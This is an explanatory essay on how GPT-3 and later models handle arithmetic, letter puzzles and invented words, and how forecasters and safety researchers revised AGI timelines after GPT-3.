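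If GPT-3 worked this way, the choice between calculation and memory was too simple. The heuristics let a model solve sums it has never seen, which a table of answers can't do. They also come from pretraining and work without examples in the prompt, which fits GPT-3's zero-shot scores. But they aren't a general method like column addition, which works for numbers of any length. The study is limited because all its numbers fit into one token and the researchers chose the categories of rules by looking at the neurons. Its problems were also written in symbols, whereas GPT-3's were in words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, text or code.

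*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for a more mathematical account. It builds on earlier work in which very small models represented numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. On a circle divided into ten parts, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 7 is at 252. These angles add up to 468 degrees, or one full turn plus 108 degrees, which is the position of 3. This gives the last digit of 13 exactly but loses the tens, so a model would need other information about the size of the answer.

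The two accounts may describe parts of the same process, because a circular feature that repeats every ten numbers can identify the last digit while other neurons narrow the range. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such features but argue that they are only part of the mechanism.

A model trained on next-token prediction can also learn to calculate, at least in a simple setting. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication and found that it could solve problems outside its training data. They chose binary because changing one digit can alter the whole answer, so averaging between similar problems doesn't work. Their results suggest that the model converted the tokens into an internal value, calculated with it and converted the result back. A model trained only on arithmetic may learn a better method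 than one trained on arithmetic mixed with everything else on the web.

### A prediction about 15-digit sums

A participant in a 2020 online discussion of GPT-3 described two ways arithmetic might improve with scale. The modest view was that GPT-4 would nearly always carry correctly in three-digit sums and do fairly well on five-digit ones, but still often miss carries across several places. The bolder view was that a model such as GPT-5 would add 15-digit numbers even if its training text had no sums with ten or more digits, because a general method of addition would be the best way to predict text about sums. The participant thought the modest view was more likely for many kinds of task.

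GPT-4 did better than the modest view predicted. When Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 version without a calculator, it correctly added 84.4 percent of seven- to nine-digit numbers written without commas and 98.9 percent of those written with them. The tests covered only 2023 models and numbers of up to nine digits, so they don't show whether current models can add 15-digit numbers unaided.

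A correct 15-digit answer from a current chatbot wouldn't settle the bolder claim either. The chatbot may have run a calculator program or written out the sum column by column, while OpenAI's 2020 tests asked for the answer straight away. More importantly, the claim was about a model that had never seen long sums, and commercial models have probably seen many. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* shows that even a few can make a large difference. Small models trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15 percent of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training set made them nearly perfect at that length.

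A test of one small general-purpose model also gives evidence against the bolder view. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Google's Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters, on sums with up to nine digits and concluded that the model hadn't learned a general rule for addition. Each prompt contained two solved sums with the same numbers of digits as the question, and adding more solved sums made only a marginal difference.

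## Scrambled and invented words as tests of new learning

GPT-3 had many chances to learn arithmetic in pretraining because people write about sums all over the web. Brown and colleagues also wanted to test it on tasks that its training text probably didn't contain. They made five puzzles in which the model must recover a distorted word, and they asked it to use invented words. They thought these were the most likely of their tasks to be new to the model.

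### Five letter puzzles

OpenAI made the puzzles from the 10,000 most frequent words of 5 to 14 letters. This table gives an example of each puzzle and the percentage of words that the largest model recovered:

| Puzzle | Model reads | Correct answer | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
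| Cycled letters | lyinevitab | inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Easier anagrams | opoepnnt | opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Harder anagrams | criroptuon | corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reversed words | stcejbo | objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

OpenAI cycled words by moving some letters from one end to the other. The easier anagrams kept the first two and last two letters in place, and the harder ones kept only the first and last.

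Brown and colleagues used symbol removal for a chart near the start of their paper. It plots accuracy against the number of examples in the prompt, for models of different sizes, with and without an instruction. Accuracy rises as the examples increase, the instruction helps, and the curves are steeper for larger models. According to the caption, the steeper curves demonstrate "improved ability to learn a task from contextual information". The full results give three scores for each size, including these:

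| Parameters | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 13 billion | 0.9 | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

The largest model led the 13-billion-parameter model by 7 points with no examples, by 39 after one example and by 40 after 100. About four-fifths of its final lead came from the first example, and almost none from the other 99. One example makes this rule obvious to a person, so a fast learner would improve at once, but so would a model that could already remove symbols and only needed the example to identify the task.

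### Whether GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt

Brown and colleagues wrote that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". Their reasons were that it could rarely do them without examples and that such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in the training text, although they couldn't confirm that the tasks were absent from it.

The low scores without examples are weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked these skills, because all five puzzles came with the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word". This is misleading for symbol removal, since the letters of "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" are already in the right order. It also doesn't mention cycling or reversing. GPT-3 may have had a skill that this instruction didn't bring out, as happened with GPT-J and addition. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022)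 includes a prompt with a differently worded instruction for each puzzle, such as telling GPT-3 to ignore punctuation and spaces. That prompt also contains solved examples, so it doesn't show how much the wording would help by itself.

GPT-3 also had some of the skill before it saw any examples. It scored 8.26 percent on 10,000 words, so it removed the symbols correctly from more than 800 of them, which can't be luck.

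Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the puzzles and their answers. Most of the matches they inspected were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak", which reads the same in both directions. The search ignored punctuation, so for symbol removal it mostly found ordinary words and couldn't show whether the puzzle itself was there. It also looked only for particular words, so it couldn't answer the more important question of whether GPT-3 had seen puzzles of the same kind. People post anagrams online, misspell words by swapping letters, and put dots between letters to get past filters. Web pages that list misspellings with their corrections closely resemble an anagram test.

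The difference in scores between one example and 100 is better evidence that the prompt contributed something. Brown and colleagues wrote that accuracy fell by half or more when they gave only one example, but their table shows falls of 32 to 43 percent on the four puzzles that GPT-3 could sometimes do. One example produced between half and two-thirds of the total gain on those puzzles. On cycled letters, some of the gain from the other 99 could come from removing doubt about the rule, because one example might look like an ordinary anagram. Symbol removal leaves little room for such doubt, yet the other 99 examples still added almost 22 points. As with long sums, they may have made GPT-3 more reliable at a procedure it already had.

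### Why reversed words were so hard

Reversing a word is easier for a person than solving an anagram, because it needs no search. An anagram can also have two answers; "tairl", for example, could be "trial" or "trail". But GPT-3 solved 39.7 percent of the easier anagrams and almost none of the reversed words. A hundred examples make the reversal rule clear, so GPT-3 probably couldn't carry out the rule, and the examples didn't teach it how.

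GPT-3 did better when more of the original word was left intact. It solved 39.7 percent of anagrams when the first two and last two letters stayed in place, but only 15.1 percent when just the first and last did. Five-letter words in the easier version have only one letter left to scramble, so unless OpenAI filtered them out, they were unchanged and a model could get them right by copying.

Tokens also make reversal harder. GPT-3 receives words as tokens rather than letters, so it has to know which letters each token contains. Inserted symbols split a word into small pieces, which makes its letters easier to identify, but a reversed word splits into unfamiliar chunks. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) describes earlier research in which RoBERTa, another token-based model, correctly spelled only just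 over a third of the words in a test.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one whose tokens carry extra information about their spelling. The extra information improved answers to questions about the letters in a word, but neither model could reverse any of 100 test words. They usually wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". OpenAI's puzzle runs in the opposite direction, from the reversed word to the original, but the result still suggests that knowing a word's letters and rearranging them are separate skills.

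Later results on the other puzzles also suggest that most of the skill comes from pretraining. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that adding examples didn't consistently improve models' scores on cycled letters or unscrambling, while larger models generally did better. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest regardless of the number of examples. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could handle sentences even when every letter in each word was out of place, though the surrounding words provide clues that OpenAI's single-word puzzles lacked.

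Tokens still affect how well recent models handle letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without examples or written reasoning, the models correctly counted the letters in 97.7 percent of English words of one token, but in only 46.2 percent of words of six or more. Longer words usually need more tokens, so length could explain part of this. But when Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, the random strings were usually easier where the difference was clear. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English.

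### Whatpus, Gigamurus and screeging

Brown and colleagues based their other test of new learning on an idea from research on how children learn words. They defined a nonexistent word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. The prompt began with an example that defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal from Tanzania and gave a person's sentence about seeing some cute whatpus in Africa. GPT-3 then received five more definitions, one at a time, with all the earlier definitions and sentences still in the prompt.

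When told that a "Gigamuru", an invented word, is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift" and added that the speaker loves to play it at home. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that some people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside for ice cream.

Brown and colleagues judged all five of GPT-3's sentences to be correct or at least plausible. They generated the sentences in one sitting and left none out, so they didn't pick the best from a larger set. But five sentences is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't score them or compare them with sentences from smaller models or people.

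To use a newly defined word, a model has to connect an unfamiliar string of letters with its definition and treat it as the right part of speech. GPT-3 did this well enough to put "screeg" into the past tense, though it spelled the result oddly. The model doesn't have to learn a new concept or new grammar, as it would if the prompt described an unfamiliar language. GPT-3 already knew about musical instruments, and almost any instrument could replace the Gigamuru in its sentence.

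GPT-3's sentences often used only part of the definition. A "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, but GPT-3 wrote about one that someone's father drives to work, which could be any car. A "yalubalu" is a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin, but GPT-3's sentence didn't describe its appearance. The sentence also mentioned a trip to Africa, which was not in the definition but was in the human-written example about whatpus. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate the exercise, but weaker evidence that it understood each word.

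### Invented words in a reasoning test

A better test would have right and wrong answers that depend on the meaning of the new word. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) built one, *WinoDict*, from the Winograd test and WinoGrande, a larger test of the same kind. In one Winograd problem, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the model must decide who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the key word with an invented one, as in "they plested violence", and defines "to plest" as to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

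They made 496 such problems, each with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. These are the percentages that two models got right, along with their scores on the original words. Davinci is the largest GPT-3 model, and PaLM 540B is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Model and problems | Invented words, no examples | Invented words, five examples | Original words, five examples |
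|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, Winograd | 60.3 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| PaLM 540B, Winograd | 65.9 | 78.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, WinoGrande | 55.0 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| PaLM 540B, WinoGrande | 60.3 | 68.5 | 85.8 |

Without seeing any examples, ten volunteers, who didn't have to be native English speakers, scored 91.7 percent on the Winograd problems with invented words and 83.3 percent on the WinoGrande ones. The models could use definitions, but much less reliably than people.

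When the researchers left out the definition, PaLM scored 52 percent on both sets, about the same as guessing, so the information about the word's meaning came from the prompt. Size also made a large difference. Curie, the next GPT-3 model down from Davinci, scored 82.8 percent on the original Winograd problems with five examples but only 59.9 percent with invented words. Since Curie could do the pronoun task, its low score suggests particular trouble using the definition. Davinci's 72.9 percent is some of the better evidence for OpenAI's view that larger models get more from their prompts.

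The scoring method complicates this a little. Eisenschlos and colleagues put the definition after the sentence, because models did better that way. For each possible answer *o*, they calculated

$$\text{score}(o)=\ln P(y,d\mid x,o)$$

where *x* is the text before the pronoun, *y* is the rest of the sentence and *d* is the definition. The model's choice is the answer with the higher score. A model could choose correctly because a phrase about being scared fits better after a sentence about councilmen than after one about demonstrators, even if it never connected that phrase with "plest". When the definition came first, as it would for someone reading a glossary, PaLM's scores fell to 72.2 percent on Winograd and 62.7 percent on WinoGrande. That is still well above guessing.

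Another objection is that every invented word had the meaning of a real one, so a model might work out that "plest" means "fear" and then solve the familiar problem. PaLM did score higher on Winograd, 88.4 percent, when it got a synonym instead of a definition. To test whether models depended on such substitutions, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 problems using meanings that have no single English word, such as that of the Spanish "estrenar", to wear a piece of clothing for the first time. With five examples, PaLM scored 76 percent and GPT-3 scored 68. The models therefore probably didn't need to swap in an English word, though 20 problems are too few to be sure. The definitions still combined ideas that the models knew.

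PaLM also had more trouble when an existing word received a new meaning, scoring 60.4 percent on WinoGrande compared with 68.5 percent when the words were invented. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process images. They readily used an invented name from the prompt for an unfamiliar object, but often kept using the usual name for a familiar one.

### Training a model to learn words

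GPT-3 had no special training in learning words from a prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models to do this. Each training set had five sentences that used the same word, which was replaced with a placeholder, as in "Susie learned to [new-token] last winter". The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Because the same placeholder stood for a different word in every set, the model couldn't store a fixed meaning for it in its weights and had to work out the current meaning from the sentences to predict well.

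Researchers trained small models from scratch on two collections of text, one consisting of speech to children. Each had fewer than 8 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears in a year. In the test, a model saw four sentences for each of four new words and had to choose which word belonged in another sentence, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The small models got 72 and 77 percent right on the two collections. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, got 71 and 78 percent.

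The researchers had removed the test words from the small models' training text, so those models can't have learned the words' meanings in training. They may have got some answers by matching topics, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. Even so, the result shows that training can give a model a general ability to use words that weren't in its training text, which is meta-learning in the older sense of the term.

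Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3 8B in the same way, which raised its scores from 71 to 79 percent and from 78 to 87 percent. In another test, the model saw a new word in one sentence and had to recognize whether it was, say, a noun or a verb in an unrelated sentence, so matching topics couldn't help. Its accuracy rose from 64 to 83 percent, where guessing would score 50.

The training changed only the numbers that represent two special tokens, the placeholder and a marker between sentences, and left the rest of the model frozen. Such a small change is unlikely to have created the ability to learn words, so most of that ability was probably already in the model, and the new tokens helped bring it out. The original Llama may also have been at a disadvantage, because its prompts used the made-up word "dax" instead of the placeholder, and the spelling of a made-up word can suggest a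 wrong meaning.

### New words in recent models

In small tests, later models have had few problems with definitions like OpenAI's. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o understood new uses of ten invented idioms, including "to wink at Pringles", after reading what they meant. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 used the surrounding sentences to sort all 40 invented verbs correctly into verbs of giving and verbs of moving something along. Both tests involve familiar kinds of meaning, and recognizing a verb's type is much easier than learning everything about how people use it.

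Real new words make a harder test. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions and estimated when each first appeared. They could then test a model on words that came into use after its training data ended. The model had to define each word, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. These are the percentages of correct definitions for words newer than each model's training data:

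| Model | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8 | 51.8 |

The models can define some words without seeing them in a sentence because many new Korean words combine parts of old ones. The rows aren't a fair ranking, since a model with more recent training data was tested on a different, smaller set of words. A language model from another company graded the definitions and agreed with a human rater 81 percent of the time. One sentence often leaves a word's meaning unclear, so even a careful human reader might miss many of these definitions.

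Kim and colleagues also looked separately at words that models had failed to define from the word alone. Given one sentence, the models correctly defined 39.8 percent of the words that predated the end of their training data and 25.8 percent of the newer ones. The newer words may have been harder, or the sentence may sometimes have helped a model retrieve a word it had partly learned in pretraining. Such partial learning doesn't explain the correct definitions of newer words well, although a few of those words may have been in use before the researchers' earliest record of them.

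## How safety researchers and forecasters read the results in 2020

In the summer of 2020, the available evidence about GPT-3 was OpenAI's paper and a growing number of samples from users with access to the model. Most of the experiments that help explain its arithmetic, puzzle solving and use of invented words came years later. Some forecasters and AI safety researchers decided that general AI was closer than they had thought, while others found the paper unremarkable.

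The argument for shorter timelines (forecasts of when general AI will exist) took several forms, but they share five steps:

1. GPT-3, a single model trained only to predict text, does many tasks that nobody trained it to do.
2. It adapts to a task after reading a few examples in its prompt.
3. Larger models gain more from the examples.
4. Companies and governments can afford to train much larger models.
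5. Making models larger may therefore produce general ability without any new idea.

OpenAI's few-shot results are the main evidence that GPT-3 adapts from examples and that larger models do this better. They only partly support the claim that GPT-3 can do many tasks, because it could do some of them without examples. The claim that models can still grow is about money and hardware. People who made the argument also noted that the loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, kept falling smoothly as models grew, and that computing power was getting cheaper.

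The conclusion that scaling will produce general ability follows only if larger models get better at learning new tasks. If they just learn more tasks in pretraining, size alone won't make them general.

### Gwern's case for scaling

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had earlier trained GPT-2 to write poetry, made a long, detailed version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. He had suspected that the benefits of size would start to run out at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that point with no noticeable change in the trend.

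Meta-learning surprised Gwern more. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarizing, he wrote, but GPT-3 had "learned how to follow directions and learn new tasks from a few examples". OpenAI had deliberately left open in its paper whether GPT-3 learned anything new from its prompts. Gwern thought it did, and he had a theory of how pretraining could produce that ability without anyone designing the model to have it.

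According to this theory, a network first reduces its errors by memorizing pieces of its training text and using superficial patterns. It could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take. But the web contains far too many sums to memorize, so with enough training the general method becomes the simpler way to predict them. Gwern applied the same reasoning to learning itself. Web text contains so many slightly different small tasks that a general procedure for learning a task eventually takes less space than a separate procedure for each one. He suggested that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been too small or trained too little to reach that point.

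Gwern also had evidence from other kinds of AI. Programs trained on hundreds of levels of a video game did well on those levels and badly on new ones, but programs trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, had found that programs with a memory, trained by reward on a series of related tasks, learned how to learn whether or not anyone intended it. These results make Gwern's theory plausible, but they are less direct evidence about GPT-3, because researchers had given those programs a series of related tasks, while GPT-3 had only whatever repetition web pages contained.

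The arithmetic results fit the theory only partly. GPT-3 solved many sums that it can't have memorized, but it did poorly on long ones. Researchers who later looked inside other models found narrow rules instead of the general method that the theory predicts.

Gwern thought there was plenty of room to test larger models. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million to train, and he thought models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. He expected models to master many benchmarks, including WinoGrande, by the time they reached about 10 trillion parameters, judging by eye from OpenAI's graphs.

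He admitted that the benchmark scores didn't convey what had impressed him. Nobody would have predicted GPT-3's jokes or working computer code from its scores on LAMBADA or WinoGrande, he wrote, and the meta-learning results might suggest them "only if you already thought meta-learning was important". He urged readers to look at samples of the model's writing. His confidence came partly from using GPT-3 and partly from a theory of learning. Someone who had only read the few-shot scores would have had less reason to share it.

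### nostalgebraist's objections

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning, published a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that several groups had already shown that bigger models do better.

nostalgebraist didn't doubt language models in general, and ran a Tumblr bot that used GPT-2. GPT-2 already seemed to know a great deal and to use words with subtlety, so benchmark scores from a much larger model added little. In the comments, the blogger drew a comparison with a dog owner who criticizes a badly designed study of empathy in dogs, and then has to argue with people who assume that the owner doubts dogs feel any.

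The main complaint was that OpenAI's "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" hardly examined learning from examples, despite its title. Many of the paper's charts plot scores against model size, but nostalgebraist found only two that plot them against the number of examples. In one, for removing symbols from words, accuracy kept rising as examples were added. In the other, for a collection of language tests called SuperGLUE, the first example helped but later ones added little, which is odd if the model was learning as it read.

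nostalgebraist then considered what the 50 solved sums in OpenAI's arithmetic prompts could be doing. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from web text, it already knew what a plus sign meant and shouldn't need them. If it worked out the meaning of the symbols from the examples, it was picking the right rule from a huge range of possible ones. That would be "a kind of non-linguistic general intelligence ability", which nostalgebraist thought very unlikely in a language model. The post also asks what the fiftieth example could tell the model that the first 49 hadn't.

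nostalgebraist guessed that OpenAI's researchers imagined a division of labour, in which pretraining taught GPT-3 arithmetic and the examples told it that arithmetic was wanted now. This is task location, and the post speaks of examples that "locate the task" a year before Reynolds and McDonell's paper made a similar argument.

Later results support only some of this reasoning. GPT-J could add but rarely did so without examples, so examples can make a large difference even when a model already has the skill. The question about the fiftieth example is harder to answer, because GPT-3 gained almost nothing after the first example on two-digit sums but kept improving on longer ones, a difference that neither explanation predicts.

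To find out which explanation was right, nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetics", invented rules that look like sums. A model that works out rules from examples should do roughly as well on these as on real sums. One commenter proposed a prompt introducing a made-up operation, "@", and listing results such as 3 @ 7 = 8. Another warned against reading too much into a failure, because many people would also fail, and IQ tests include such puzzles for that reason. Two years later, the researchers who replaced "plus" with "#" ran an easier version of this test, since the rule was still ordinary addition. GPT-J still did far worse than on sums written with "plus".

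### Whether the curves jumped

The argument continued in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. There, nostalgebraist was pessimistic about what few-shot learning might achieve in much larger models, and argued that fine-tuning would always be better for practical work. In nostalgebraist's view, few-shot scores varied too much between tasks to show general reasoning, since arithmetic appeared only in very large models and knowledge of everyday physics was poor at every size. Few-shot learning also didn't look to nostalgebraist like a promising part of a future AGI, because performance on most tasks showed no clear trend toward human level.

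A commenter called dxu replied that a flat curve could mean either that the model's design was wrong for the task or that all the models so far were too small. In the second case, scores could rise suddenly at a larger size, as when a substance melts or boils. dxu listed eight tests, including arithmetic, symbol removal and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, on which scores had been flat or erratic in smaller models and then climbed. nostalgebraist at first thought this was a fair point, but after going back to the graphs decided that the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise".

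On arithmetic, dxu was right. Each of OpenAI's arithmetic tests has 2,000 problems, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, for a score of 80 percent is only about one point:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{2000}}\approx 0.009$$

The largest model beat the second-largest by 72 points on three-digit addition and by 40 on symbol removal, which is far too much to be noise. nostalgebraist had already accepted that trends on artificial tasks like these were more encouraging. The objection that the gains could be noise is stronger for language tests such as BoolQ and ANLI, where they were much smaller. The clearest jumps also came on tests with exact-match scoring, which can exaggerate them.

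A flat curve can also understate a model's ability. nostalgebraist listed WiC, the test of word meanings, among the tests where few-shot scores had levelled off below those of fine-tuned models. Another commenter replied that someone had since closed half of that gap by rewriting the prompt. That would make it a case of capability overhang, which is ability that a model has but users haven't yet learned to draw out.

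Gwern also joined the discussion, and nostalgebraist asked him what he thought the paper's main significance was. Gwern took the question as feigned ignorance and accused nostalgebraist of bad faith, and nostalgebraist replied that the question was sincere. They didn't get as far as discussing whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in its prompt.

Other commenters saw general reasoning in the arithmetic scores. One called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI" and wrote that it had just reached primary school. Another thought it "almost certain" that the model worked out rules from its prompt, because its scores rose sharply from the zero-shot to the few-shot tests with no change to its weights. But GPT-J's scores also rose sharply, even though it already knew how to add.

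### Critics outside the safety community

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, had used tests much like OpenAI's invented-word test in his critique of GPT-2, as nostalgebraist pointed out. GPT-3's plausible sentence using the invented word "Gigamuru" was therefore a partial answer to his critique, and nostalgebraist was puzzled that OpenAI gave the result so little emphasis.

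Marcus continued to use arithmetic as evidence against language models. A 2022 post on the blog New Savanna relays two of his examples from a video, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding three-digit ones, and raises the question of why models have such trouble with procedures that people understand completely. The multiplication example fits GPT-3 well, but the addition example fits less well because GPT-3 solved most three-digit sums after seeing examples.

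Other critics marked up passages that GPT-3 had written, calling a sudden switch to a pig a non sequitur and a sentence about "the spirit of the season" meaningless. nostalgebraist defended the text, asking how the critics could call the sentence meaningless without knowing which season it was. Such disputes are hard to settle because a story has no single correct continuation.

### Forecasts that moved

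Several people published their forecasts from before and after GPT-3. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher, first wrote his down in 2015. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI", AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She published a long report in 2020 and revised her estimates in *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave his forecasts in a comment on nostalgebraist's post.

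| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | Year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance | 2045 | 2035 |
| Irpan | Year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance | 2050 | 2045 |
| Irpan | Year by which AGI has a 90 percent chance | 2070 | 2070 |
| Kokotajlo | Chance that language models can be scaled up | 60% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | Chance that some sort of transformative AI is within five years | 20% | 30% |
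| A commenter on nostalgebraist's post | Chance that scaling current techniques leads to superintelligence | under 30% | over 60% |
| A commenter in another forum discussion | Time until human-level AGI has a 50 percent chance | 40 years | 10 years |
| Cotra | Year by which transformative AI has a 50 percent chance | about 2050 | about 2040 |

The commenter who went from under 30 percent to over 60 relied most directly on the few-shot results, citing the jumps that dxu had listed and GPT-3's ability to "perform non-linguistic reasoning" from a prompt. The commenter had also tried several ways to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, and all had failed.

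The participant whose estimate went from 40 years to 10 gave no detailed reason, commenting in a discussion of what people with access to GPT-3 had made it do. Another participant had been most affected by a case in which GPT-3 seemed to infer that it should write Harry Potter parodies in different styles. That is an example of following a prompt, but it is very different from scoring higher on arithmetic when the prompt includes 50 solved problems.

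Irpan had shortened his timeline before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but the model prompted him to write about it. In 2015 he had expected a shortage of labelled data to slow progress. He estimated that a model ten times larger would need roughly 4 to 50 times as much data, which people would have to label. Methods that learn from unlabelled data, such as the one used to train GPT-3 on ordinary web text, then improved faster than he expected. He also decided that he had underestimated how much research tools improve, and he raised the share of progress toward AGI that he credited to computing power from 50 to 65 percent.

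Irpan didn't think GPT-3 "by itself" was a reason to change his forecast radically. He was impressed by how many tasks it could do when prompted, especially writing code, but he also wrote that it had no way to learn anything it hadn't already learned by predicting text. He therefore moved his forecast earlier while holding something close to the task-location view, which is that a prompt locates a task the model has already learned.

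Kokotajlo's two estimates show which part of the argument GPT-3 strengthened for him. A standard way to measure the strength of evidence is to compare the odds of a claim before and after it:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}=\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Raising a probability from 60 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 6, while raising it from 20 to 30 percent multiplies them by about 1.7. So for Kokotajlo, GPT-3 was strong evidence that language models could keep growing and much weaker evidence that transformative AI was near. He said he had half expected an unknown obstacle to stop scaling, and that GPT-3 had changed his gut feeling more than his numerical estimates.

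The overall pattern of few-shot scores was weak evidence that GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompts. The pattern was about as likely if the examples only helped the model locate tasks it had already learned in training, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1.

### Why Cotra's forecast changed

Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when someone could afford it. She thought such a model would probably need to learn new skills efficiently, and that developers might have to train it on many skills that would each take a person hours or longer to learn. This would make training very expensive, because the model might have to work for hours before anyone could tell whether it had learned a skill, whereas a next-token predictor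 like GPT-3 gets feedback after about a second's worth of text.

Two years later, Cotra shortened her timeline, mainly because she thought AI might transform the world by automating most AI research, without first being able to do nearly every remote job. Her second reason was that such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, since it could use the huge amount of existing code and do work close to what it had seen in training. She also gave more weight to the possibility that scaled-up language models would be enough, and corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy, which had been nearly ten times too low.

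In a footnote, Cotra explains why few-shot learning had little to do with this. A person who knows French and English would understand a translation prompt almost at once after seeing two examples. GPT-3 also knows both languages, so this kind of prompt tests only learning that takes as long as reading the examples. Better evidence would be a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. By 2022, she hadn't seen language models use many rounds of back-and-forth to learn skills they definitely lacked. So her timeline became shorter partly because she no longer thought AI needed the ability that enthusiasts believed GPT-3 had shown.

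### How the predictions turned out

In 2020 Gwern correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep producing better results, but he expected few organizations to change their research plans and thought an "arms race" was unlikely. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reports that several organizations had instead built their own versions of GPT-3, and that Google Brain and DeepMind had made scaling a priority. He then predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. In a later note he calls this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success pushed those companies to release their own models.

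Models also grew in a different way than he had expected in 2020. Cotra's report had assumed, based on early research, that the amount of training data *D* should grow more slowly than the number of parameters *N*. A 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow together:

$$D\propto N^{0.8}\quad\text{(2020 report)}\qquad\qquad D\propto N\quad\text{(Chinchilla)}$$

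A model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data under the first rule and ten times as much under the second. After this result, Gwern no longer expected a race to trillions of parameters. He predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters on every token, and that developers would train models of about that size on more data. The fourth step of the argument, that models could still grow, was therefore more accurate for total computation than for parameters.

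Cotra's 2020 forecast looks too late to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms. She had expected the effective computing power behind AI training, which combines hardware and better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year. Later data put the figure at 10.7. Over five years, that difference adds up to a factor of more than 200:

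$$\left(\frac{10.7}{3.6}\right)^5\approx 232$$

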